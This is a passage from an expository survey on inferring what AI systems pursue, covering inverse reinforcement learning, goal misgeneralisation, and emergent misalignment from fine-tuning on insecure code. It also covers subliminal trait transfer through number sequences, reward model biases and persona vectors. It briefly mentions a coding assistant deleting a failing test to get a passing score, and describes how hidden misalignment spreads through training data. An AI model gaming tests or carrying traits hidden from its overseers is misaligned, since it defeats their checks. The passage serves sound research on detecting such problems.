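In language models, P and *u* are hard to separate. To predict the next move in a record of the bribed player's game, a network has to represent that he is trying to lose. A system trained on human text therefore represents what people pursue. It also acts by predicting, so if its developers let it write the next move, it will tend to write the one such a player would make, even though nobody gave it a goal of its own. On this view, someone who knew how a model represents people would know a good deal about what it will pursue.

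The argument is strong for a network that has only learned to predict text. It also narrows the range of likely goals, since people mostly write about things people want. But the same network has learned to predict the honest player. Which of the two it imitates depends on the text it is continuing and on any later training. A description of how the network represents people doesn't include either of these.

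### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Even if we can't tell what a system pursues from its concepts, we might be able to tell from its behaviour. Reinforcement learning looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and infers the reward the agent seems to be maximising. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates it to revealed preferences in economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they choose.

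Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the trivial example of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every behaviour earns the same under this reward, so every behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it relies on a rule that the researcher chose rather than inferred from the behaviour.

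Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious family of equivalent rewards. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. The original reward R then has the same optimal policies as

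R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where action *a* takes the agent from *s* to *s*′.

In a simple example, a robot is in a row of three rooms: a hall, an office and a charging room, where the task ends. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the charging room and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We assign the office a potential of 10 and the other rooms a potential of 0.

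| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to office | 0 | 9 |
| Office to charging room | 1 | −9 |
| Office to hall | 0 | −10 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the office | 0 | −1 |

The robot's best plan under both R and R′ is to go straight to the charging room, although anyone who read R′ would think that it seeks the office and avoids the charging room. Walking from the hall to the charging room is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under R and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under R′. A round trip from the hall to the office and back is worth nothing under either, since its value under R′ is 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. The best plan stays the same for any potentials, because along any route each Φ after the first is added once and subtracted once, which cancels it out. Only −Φ of the starting room remains, and it shifts the value of every route from that room by the same amount.

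Without the cancelling penalty for leaving the office, a bonus of 9 for entering it would make the robot walk back and forth forever, because that would be worth about 47 and charging only 9.9. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses without cancelling penalties. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

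Watching the robot learn wouldn't necessarily reveal its reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with suitably different estimates of how much reward to expect. For a broad class of policies, an observer could not tell the two learners apart. The robot's apparent liking for the office could therefore come from its reward or just from an initial guess about where the reward is.

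If an objective is what behaviour reliably brings about, R and R′ give the robot the same objective as long as γ stays at 0.9, but changing γ can make the robot behave differently under the two rewards. A less patient robot, with γ = 0.5, would still go and charge under R. Under the R′ in the table, it would do better to enter the office and stay there (worth 9 − 1 = 8) than to continue to the charging room (worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this kind of difference to resolve the ambiguity. They study agents that are also rewarded for keeping their choices varied, and show that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify a reward that all the demonstrations share.

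### Telling wants from mistakes

We have assumed so far that the agent is good at getting what it wants. But a chess player who loses every game may want to lose and be very good at it, or want to win and be very bad at it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if *p*(R) = π. Any reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

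Scientists who face many explanations of the same facts usually prefer the simplest, so one might choose the planner and reward that take the shortest computer program to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can produce π by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than π. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does in each state and 0 for anything else, and its planner grabs the largest immediate reward. It describes the agent as perfectly rational, whatever the agent does.
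3. A reasonable pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify the agent's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need the size of this effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise where it used to maximise gives another pair that fits, at almost no extra length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

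The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. They prove the other steps for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Simplicity still doesn't determine the objective if it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

This problem is less serious for someone who only wants to predict the agent, because an observer who knows the whole policy already knows what the agent will do. But the agent's objective matters when its abilities change. After taking lessons, the losing chess player will start to win if he wanted to win, and will lose more skilfully if he didn't. Similarly, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test may have misunderstood its instructions or may be after a passing score. A more capable successor would presumably stop making the mistake in the first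 case, but get better at getting a passing score in the second.

People constantly attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and they often agree on these attributions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. These assumptions may work poorly for a network whose history is very different from a person's.

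### What different data can identify

The ambiguity also depends on the kind of data an observer has, such as observations of an agent's behaviour or a rater's judgements of which of two stretches of behaviour is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculated what ambiguity would remain with unlimited data of each kind. The table summarises four of their results.

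| Data | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with random errors of a known kind | Adding potentials, and redistributing reward among an action's possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least its scale, and in some environments nearly everything except the order of the rewards |
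| The same comparisons with random errors of a known kind | Only the reward for events that can't happen |

It may seem odd that a rater who makes errors is more informative than one who doesn't. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, the rater prefers the second of two stretches with probability

e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two stretches and β sets how reliable the rater is. With β = 1, the rater picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. The error rate therefore reveals how much better it is. A perfect rater would choose correctly every time in both cases and so would reveal only the order. An order is not enough for decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to accept a middling result or gamble on getting the best or the worst. But the advantage exists only if the errors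 really follow the formula, and people's errors may not.

Redistribution is the more dangerous kind of ambiguity. Suppose pressing a lift button takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for either floor, and another gives 10 for the first and −10 for the second. Both average 0, so the robot treats the button the same way under either function. Then a technician changes the lift so that it always goes to the second floor. Pressing the button still gives 0 under the first reward function, but it now gives −10 under the second, so a robot with that function will avoid the button if it can.

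Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can give any average value to every action whose consequences change in a new environment, so no guarantee about that environment is possible. The result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, it can't be redistributed among the action's possible outcomes.

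### An agent whose goal is known

Even knowing the reward isn't always enough to predict an agent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts as if it maximises a known utility according to a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to cure as many patients as possible.

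| Blood pressure in training | Share of patients | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 1 in 2 | All |
| Poor | 60% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

In training, B cures 60% of patients overall and A cures 40%. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The drug changes nothing for the 40% who already had good blood pressure. B's cure rate in that group is 0.5 higher than A's, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B's overall advantage. But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to A or B once a drug has improved their blood pressure, and they may differ from the first group in fitness or other ways that affect the treatment. B's overall advantage could therefore range from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, if A cures all of them and B cures none, to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, if B cures all of them and A cures none.

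Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match the training data exactly. In one, B cures 80% of the patients on the drug and A cures 20%. In the other, B cures 40% and A cures 80%. An AI that has learned the first model will choose B, and one that has learned the second will choose A, although both have the objective of curing patients and behaved identically in training.

The prediction would have been safe if the new situation had been more common in training. If 80% of patients had good blood pressure and the cure rates were the same, B's advantage would lie between 0.2 and 0.6 (0.4 ± 0.2), so the AI would have to choose B. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision when the new environment fixes some variables at known values, and show that data from several environments narrows the range of possible advantages. But if an observer knows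 only which variables will behave differently, and not how, no amount of training behaviour rules out any decision.

The paper also considers an AI that has learned its own concept of health, which the observer can't see. Suppose that when the medical test indicates a cure, the AI's concept agrees at least 90% of the time. B's possible advantage by the AI's concept then ranges from −0.64 to 0.82, compared with an original range of −0.4 to 0.8. If the observer assumes nothing about how the test relates to the AI's concept, the range is −1 to 1, which includes every possible value. The narrower range depends on already knowing roughly how close the AI's objective is to the intended one, which is a serious limitation for anyone trying to discover an unknown objective.

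### The charger and the red mat

A variant of the robot example shows how the right data can still settle the question. Engineers train a robot to return to its charger when its battery runs low, and in every training run the charger stands on a red mat. As with the warehouse robot and its green lamp, training leaves open whether the robot has learned to seek the charger or to seek red. By Bayes' rule, each run changes the odds between these two hypotheses as follows:

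new odds = old odds × P(run | seeks charger) / P(run | seeks red).

Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the robot does in training, so the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1. Observing more training runs therefore never changes the odds. An engineer who starts out thinking "seek red" is ten times as likely, perhaps because a camera detects colour more easily than shape, should still think so after a million runs.

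The engineers then move the charger to a bare patch of floor and leave the mat in the opposite corner. Suppose the robot goes to the wrong place 10% of the time, whichever thing it seeks. A trip to the charger has a probability of 0.9 if the robot seeks the charger and 0.1 if it seeks red, so each such trip multiplies the odds in favour of "seek charger" by 9. Three trips to the charger multiply them by 9³ = 729. Even odds become 729 to 1, and the engineer who favoured "seek red" by ten to one now favours "seek charger" by about 73 to 1. If one of the three trips goes to the mat instead, the three together multiply the odds by 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 9.

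Probing the robot's network after training would not have distinguished between the hypotheses as well, because a robot with either objective might represent both chargers and redness. Both help it predict what its camera will show next.

The figure of 729 compares only two hypotheses. If the charger hums, "seek the humming" predicts all three trips just as well as "seek the charger", and the engineers would need a silent charger to tell the two hypotheses apart. A robot that seeks the charger during tests and red at other times would also pass. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If glare hid the mat from the camera on all three trips, the three trips together should count as little more evidence than one.

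### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker hand in which a player's behaviour can't reveal her goal but her reasoning might. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing as if he had that pair. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

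Now suppose that Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read the code would know which version was running, as long as the variables called "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" stand for those things. For a neural network, researchers would have to rely on labels from probes or sparse autoencoders, and those labels can be wrong.

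Interventions reduce the dependence on labels. Changing the program's record of Bob's behaviour would affect only the Alice who loves him. Suppressing only the representation of red should disrupt a robot that seeks red more than one that seeks the charger. Researchers would still have to find the right representation and change it without disturbing anything else. Even then, they would learn what guides the robot only in the situations they tested, and a different cue might guide it in others.

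### Where the theorems stop applying

Most of these theorems show which explanations are possible, but not how likely each one is. The process that trains a network may produce some objectives much more often than others. If training with a red mat nearly always produced robots that seek red, an engineer who knew this could predict the robot's objective from the training set-up alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity doesn't rule this out, because it measures simplicity by the length of a computer program, and gradient descent may tend towards solutions that are simple in some other sense.

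The theorems on rewards also assume a fixed policy and a finite set of states that the agent can fully observe. A chatbot's input is only the text of a conversation, and the same long text may never recur. Many of the theorems assume that the agent has a stable reward. Khan and colleagues found that a language model's stated preferences shift with the wording of the question. One possible explanation is that no single reward function accounts for all the answers, in which case more data would not identify one.

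Real cases are harder than the theory in other respects. Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer has unlimited data and an accurate account of how the agent or the rater makes errors. They point out that people's demonstrations are rarely optimal or random in exactly the assumed way. An observer with a wrong account of the errors could become more confident in the wrong reward as data accumulates. In the charger example, this would happen if the robot sought red but a camera fault made it mistake the charger for the mat. Every trip to the charger would then look like more evidence that it was seeking the charger.

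## Experiments on how training data shapes what a system pursues

When several objectives fit a system's training equally well, researchers can use theory to list them but need experiments to find out which one training will produce. They build the ambiguity into the training data, train a system on it, and then test the system in situations where the candidate objectives lead to different behaviour.

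### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to earn points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

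They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system in a new situation competently pursues an objective that matched the intended one only in training. The term does not cover an agent that gets stuck or dies on unfamiliar levels.

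Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. In a similar experiment with mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. But the agent kept relying on the location until that area was quite large.

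Other experiments showed which of two cues an agent would follow when the training data favoured neither. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour rather than shape. That preference must have come from the network or the training method, because colour and shape had always occurred together in training.

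It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent had an objective or just a habit. To test whether it was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Persisting under changed circumstances is a sign of an objective, but a rule like "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behaviour without any representation of a place to reach.

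The test also showed that a network's estimates of reward can be a misleading guide to its objective. During training, a component called the critic estimated how much reward lay ahead, and the agent learned from those estimates. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Someone who looked only at these estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

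### A cheese signal in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of these maze agents. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. The agent was then tested on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at some point, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

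The agent's choice depended partly on the maze, and a statistical model using only three distances, such as the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted it with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it.

The researchers then looked at a layer with 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations. In 11 of the grids, high activations marked the location of the cheese. They replaced those 11 grids with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese.

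Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze, past the real cheese. But the researchers couldn't send it everywhere, and the edit worked less well the further a target lay from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent more effectively than editing all 11 grids, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

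These experiments are better evidence of an objective than the CoinRun result, because the agent found its way to whatever place the edited signal marked, which a fixed habit of heading up and right would not have achieved. But a researcher who found only the cheese signal might conclude that the agent seeks cheese, and would be wrong about its behavior in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork.

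### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent trained on levels with four boxes and four targets had learned to plan. Its designers had not given it an explicit model of the game that it could use to look ahead.

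The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

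Next they built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. To change the agent's plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow pointing along the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random directions |
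|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level after the researchers changed how it did so. Such successes are hard to explain as a fixed sequence of moves. However, the experiment didn't test whether the agent's objective was the intended one, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

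### Bad code and bad behaviour

In these games, researchers could list the likely objectives before they started. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a result with language models that was much harder to foresee. They fine-tuned finished models, meaning they trained them further, on a narrow set of answers containing code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. This became known as *emergent misalignment*. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

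Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the faults in the code can't be the whole explanation. It evidently matters whether the answer gives someone what they asked for or slips a fault into their program. The model must therefore have learned something about the kind of assistant that writes such answers.

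Other researchers looked for a representation that could explain the spread. The survey describes an experiment by Soligo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. They found a single direction in its activations that separated misaligned answers from ordinary ones. Adding this direction to the normal model caused as many as 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. Another group used a sparse autoencoder and found a feature for a misaligned persona. A persona is a pattern of behaviour that fits a short description of a character.

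Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked each copy's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, by their contribution to the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.

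These results describe what models write, usually in single replies that another language model grades. They show that a disposition has spread to new subjects, but they don't establish whether the model would work towards a harmful end over many steps.

### How well the effect has held up

A group with no special interest in the basic finding replicated it while working on steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests that smaller models don't reliably show it. The high rates in Llama and in Haseeb and Tahir's model, which has only 3 billion parameters, fit poorly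 with that suggestion.

Differences in the training data may explain part of the disagreement. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote advice as coding tasks and coding tasks as advice without changing the content, and the rate of misaligned answers fell significantly. It also challenges the idea of a common misaligned direction. A model trained on bad medical advice became *more* misaligned when the direction found with insecure code was removed, but less misaligned when its own direction was removed.

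*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on differences in the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model.

The amount of training matters too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the training data fell. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. So two developers could train the same model on the same data for different lengths of time and get different characters.

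### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found some order in this variety. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, such as home repairs. Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain),

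where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. At 84% in medicine, the prediction for repairs would be 50%.

Each pair of domains has its own line. The researchers tested the lines by fitting them to all but one model and predicting the results for the one left out. The median prediction explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was an exception for one pair of domains, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

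Changing the learning rate or adding common limits on update size had little effect on the slope for unsafe advice. These changes mainly moved models along the same line, so less spread came with less learning. Restricting the updates to a few layers changed the slope. For medicine and repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For flattery, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the trait appeared about as often in new domains as in the old one.

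### A preference for owls hidden in numbers

A careful reader can see the faults in the insecure code. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used training data with no such visible clue. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these sequences and asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

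They call this *subliminal learning*, and misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way. The teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of aligned teachers. When the student was trained on correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead of number sequences, the rate was about 8%.

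Putting the same numbers in a model's prompt, without training on them, had no effect, so the model evidently cannot acquire the preference from context alone.

Cloud and colleagues explain the transfer with a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Suppose that learning to love owls changed the teacher's weights by a small amount **Δ**. On some unrelated input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J**Δ**, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student's loss is the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, one small step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJ**Δ**, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

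**Δ** · (ηJᵀJ**Δ**) = η‖J**Δ**‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. For example, in a network with two weights, the teacher's weights might change by (0.2, −0.1). If the output on an unrelated input is the first weight plus three times the second, it changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With η = 1, imitating that output changes the student's weights by −0.1 × (1, 3) = (−0.1, −0.3). The first weight moves in the wrong direction, but the overlap is 0.2 × (−0.1) + (−0.1) × (−0.3) = 0.01, which is positive. If the student had different starting weights, its outputs would depend on its weights differently, and the overlap could be negative.

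The theorem covers only a single small step, and the overlap may be tiny. But it fits the main pattern in the experiments, where transfer generally failed between different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that models don't need the same starting weights for traits to pass between them. In Pythia, a family of small open models, traits passed between models with different starting weights, including models of different sizes, which can't share starting weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer but not a necessary one. But it means a developer can't rely on different starting weights to prevent transfer.

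Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it less consistent in open models, where it didn't appear at all for some animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation on the GPT models, where the effect was most reliable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

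The trait is easier to find in the trained model than in the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single direction in the activations was both necessary and sufficient for the transferred preference. The directions in teacher and student were nearly the same. This doesn't make the preference an objective, because a model that states a preference for owls when asked may not act on it.

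### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

Subliminal learning shows that training data can carry a hidden influence. A model can also already have preferences when it starts training on ordinary data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, which developers usually make by training a language model further. Each was built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

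Each reward model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for one Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for a Llama-based model, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The new study used 54 questions and lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency* (success, skill) or *communion* (friendship, family). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the questions asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

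The original language models already differed in this way before anyone trained them on preferences. To compare two of them, the researchers scored each word by

½(*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give it as an answer. The difference of logarithms can be read as the reward that would turn the first model into the second. The weight ½(*p* + *q*) keeps out words that neither model would ever say. A word that goes from 10% to 40% scores about 0.35, while one that goes from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost nothing, although its probability has grown a thousandfold. Going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models they compared.

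Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings. The gap between the models built on Gemma and Llama narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 or more human comparisons, it mostly closed. But a model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method on more than 630,000.

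Using such a reward model passes the bias on twice. The usual method aims for a final model in which the probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

π(*y*) · e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where π is the language model before this training, *r* is the reward and β sets how much the reward counts. If both come from Gemma, its leaning towards communion enters through π and again through *r*. The researchers infer this effect from the highest-scoring words and did not train chatbots on the rewards to measure it. Their main result is firm, though. Someone who had examined every human preference in the data would still not have known which values the reward model would favour.

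### Projecting training data onto a trait

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to take the model into account in 2025. Their *persona vectors* are directions for traits such as flattery. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It can be used to predict how a set of training data will change a model before any training takes place:

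1. Collect answers from the model that show the trait and answers that don't. The difference between their average activations, as in ordinary steering, is the persona vector **v**.
2. Run each answer *y*ᵢ from the training data through the model and record its activations **h**(*y*ᵢ).
3. Do the same for the answer *y*′ᵢ that the model itself would give to the same question.
4. Measure how much further the training answers lie along **v**:

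projection difference = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ (**h**(*y*ᵢ) − **h**(*y*′ᵢ)) · **v** / ‖**v**‖.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the vector for flattery is (3, 4), which has length 5. A training answer with activations (2, 3) has a projection of (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.6. If the model's own answer has activations (1, 1), its projection is (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.4. The difference of 2.2 suggests that training on this answer would make the model more flattering. If the model already flattered as much as the training data does, the difference would be about zero, and training on the same answers should change the model little. Because the training text is the same in both cases, a reader could not tell them apart from the text alone.

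The score can also identify individual examples, including some that text-only filters miss. The method also provides a way to test its explanation. If training makes a model more flattering by pushing its activations along **v**, then adding **v** artificially during training should remove the need for that push. The textbook describes adding **v** this way as a means of preventing unwanted changes in personality.

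The directions appear to be stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved while it was still learning to predict text, and found that they could still steer the finished chatbot. Later training seems to strengthen or weaken existing personas more than it creates new ones, which would explain why a narrow set of examples can have such broad effects.

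The method's main limitation is that someone has to name the trait first. A projection onto a flattery vector won't detect a liking for owls. Even with an owl vector, the method might miss the number sequences, since a model that only reads them shows no sign of the preference.

### When reading the data is enough

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much one can predict from training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Forecasters then had to predict which behaviours would increase for data sets and models they had not seen. About 22% of the behaviours increased.

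Leading language models that read a sample of the data predicted its effects poorly. The best reached an AUROC of 0.653, where guessing gives 0.5. Asking a model to predict how it would itself change gave results below chance. A more elaborate system reached 0.801. It uses a language model to investigate the data and rate how consistently the data pushes towards each kind of bad behaviour. A simple regression then combines these ratings with the target model's behaviour before training and with how often each behaviour had increased in other models that had already been trained and tested. The system's average squared error was 0.134, a modest improvement on the error of about 0.17 from always answering "22%".

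Reading the training data worked best for predicting general corruption. A data set's highest rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of bad behaviours that increased. This is consistent with the insecure code example, where a reader who asks what sort of assistant would write such answers might guess that the bad behaviour will spread. Similarly, a reader of the CoinRun levels could notice that the coin never moves and would then know what to test, but couldn't predict which way the agent would go.

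Predicting what the reward models would pursue required knowing the starting model, since their data was the same, and predicting the result of the owl experiment required knowing where the numbers came from. In the remaining cases, only testing the trained system showed what it would pursue. Nothing in the data showed that an agent would follow colour over shape, or that the CoinRun agent would run through the wall even though its own critic placed the reward in front of the wall. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers train the model, test it in one domain and use the line to predict its behaviour in the others.

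The results also depend on the test. Chen and colleagues removed the examples their system had flagged in UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on everything, but hardly any better in an audit based on open-ended conversations.

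## Audits that try to read an objective from a finished model

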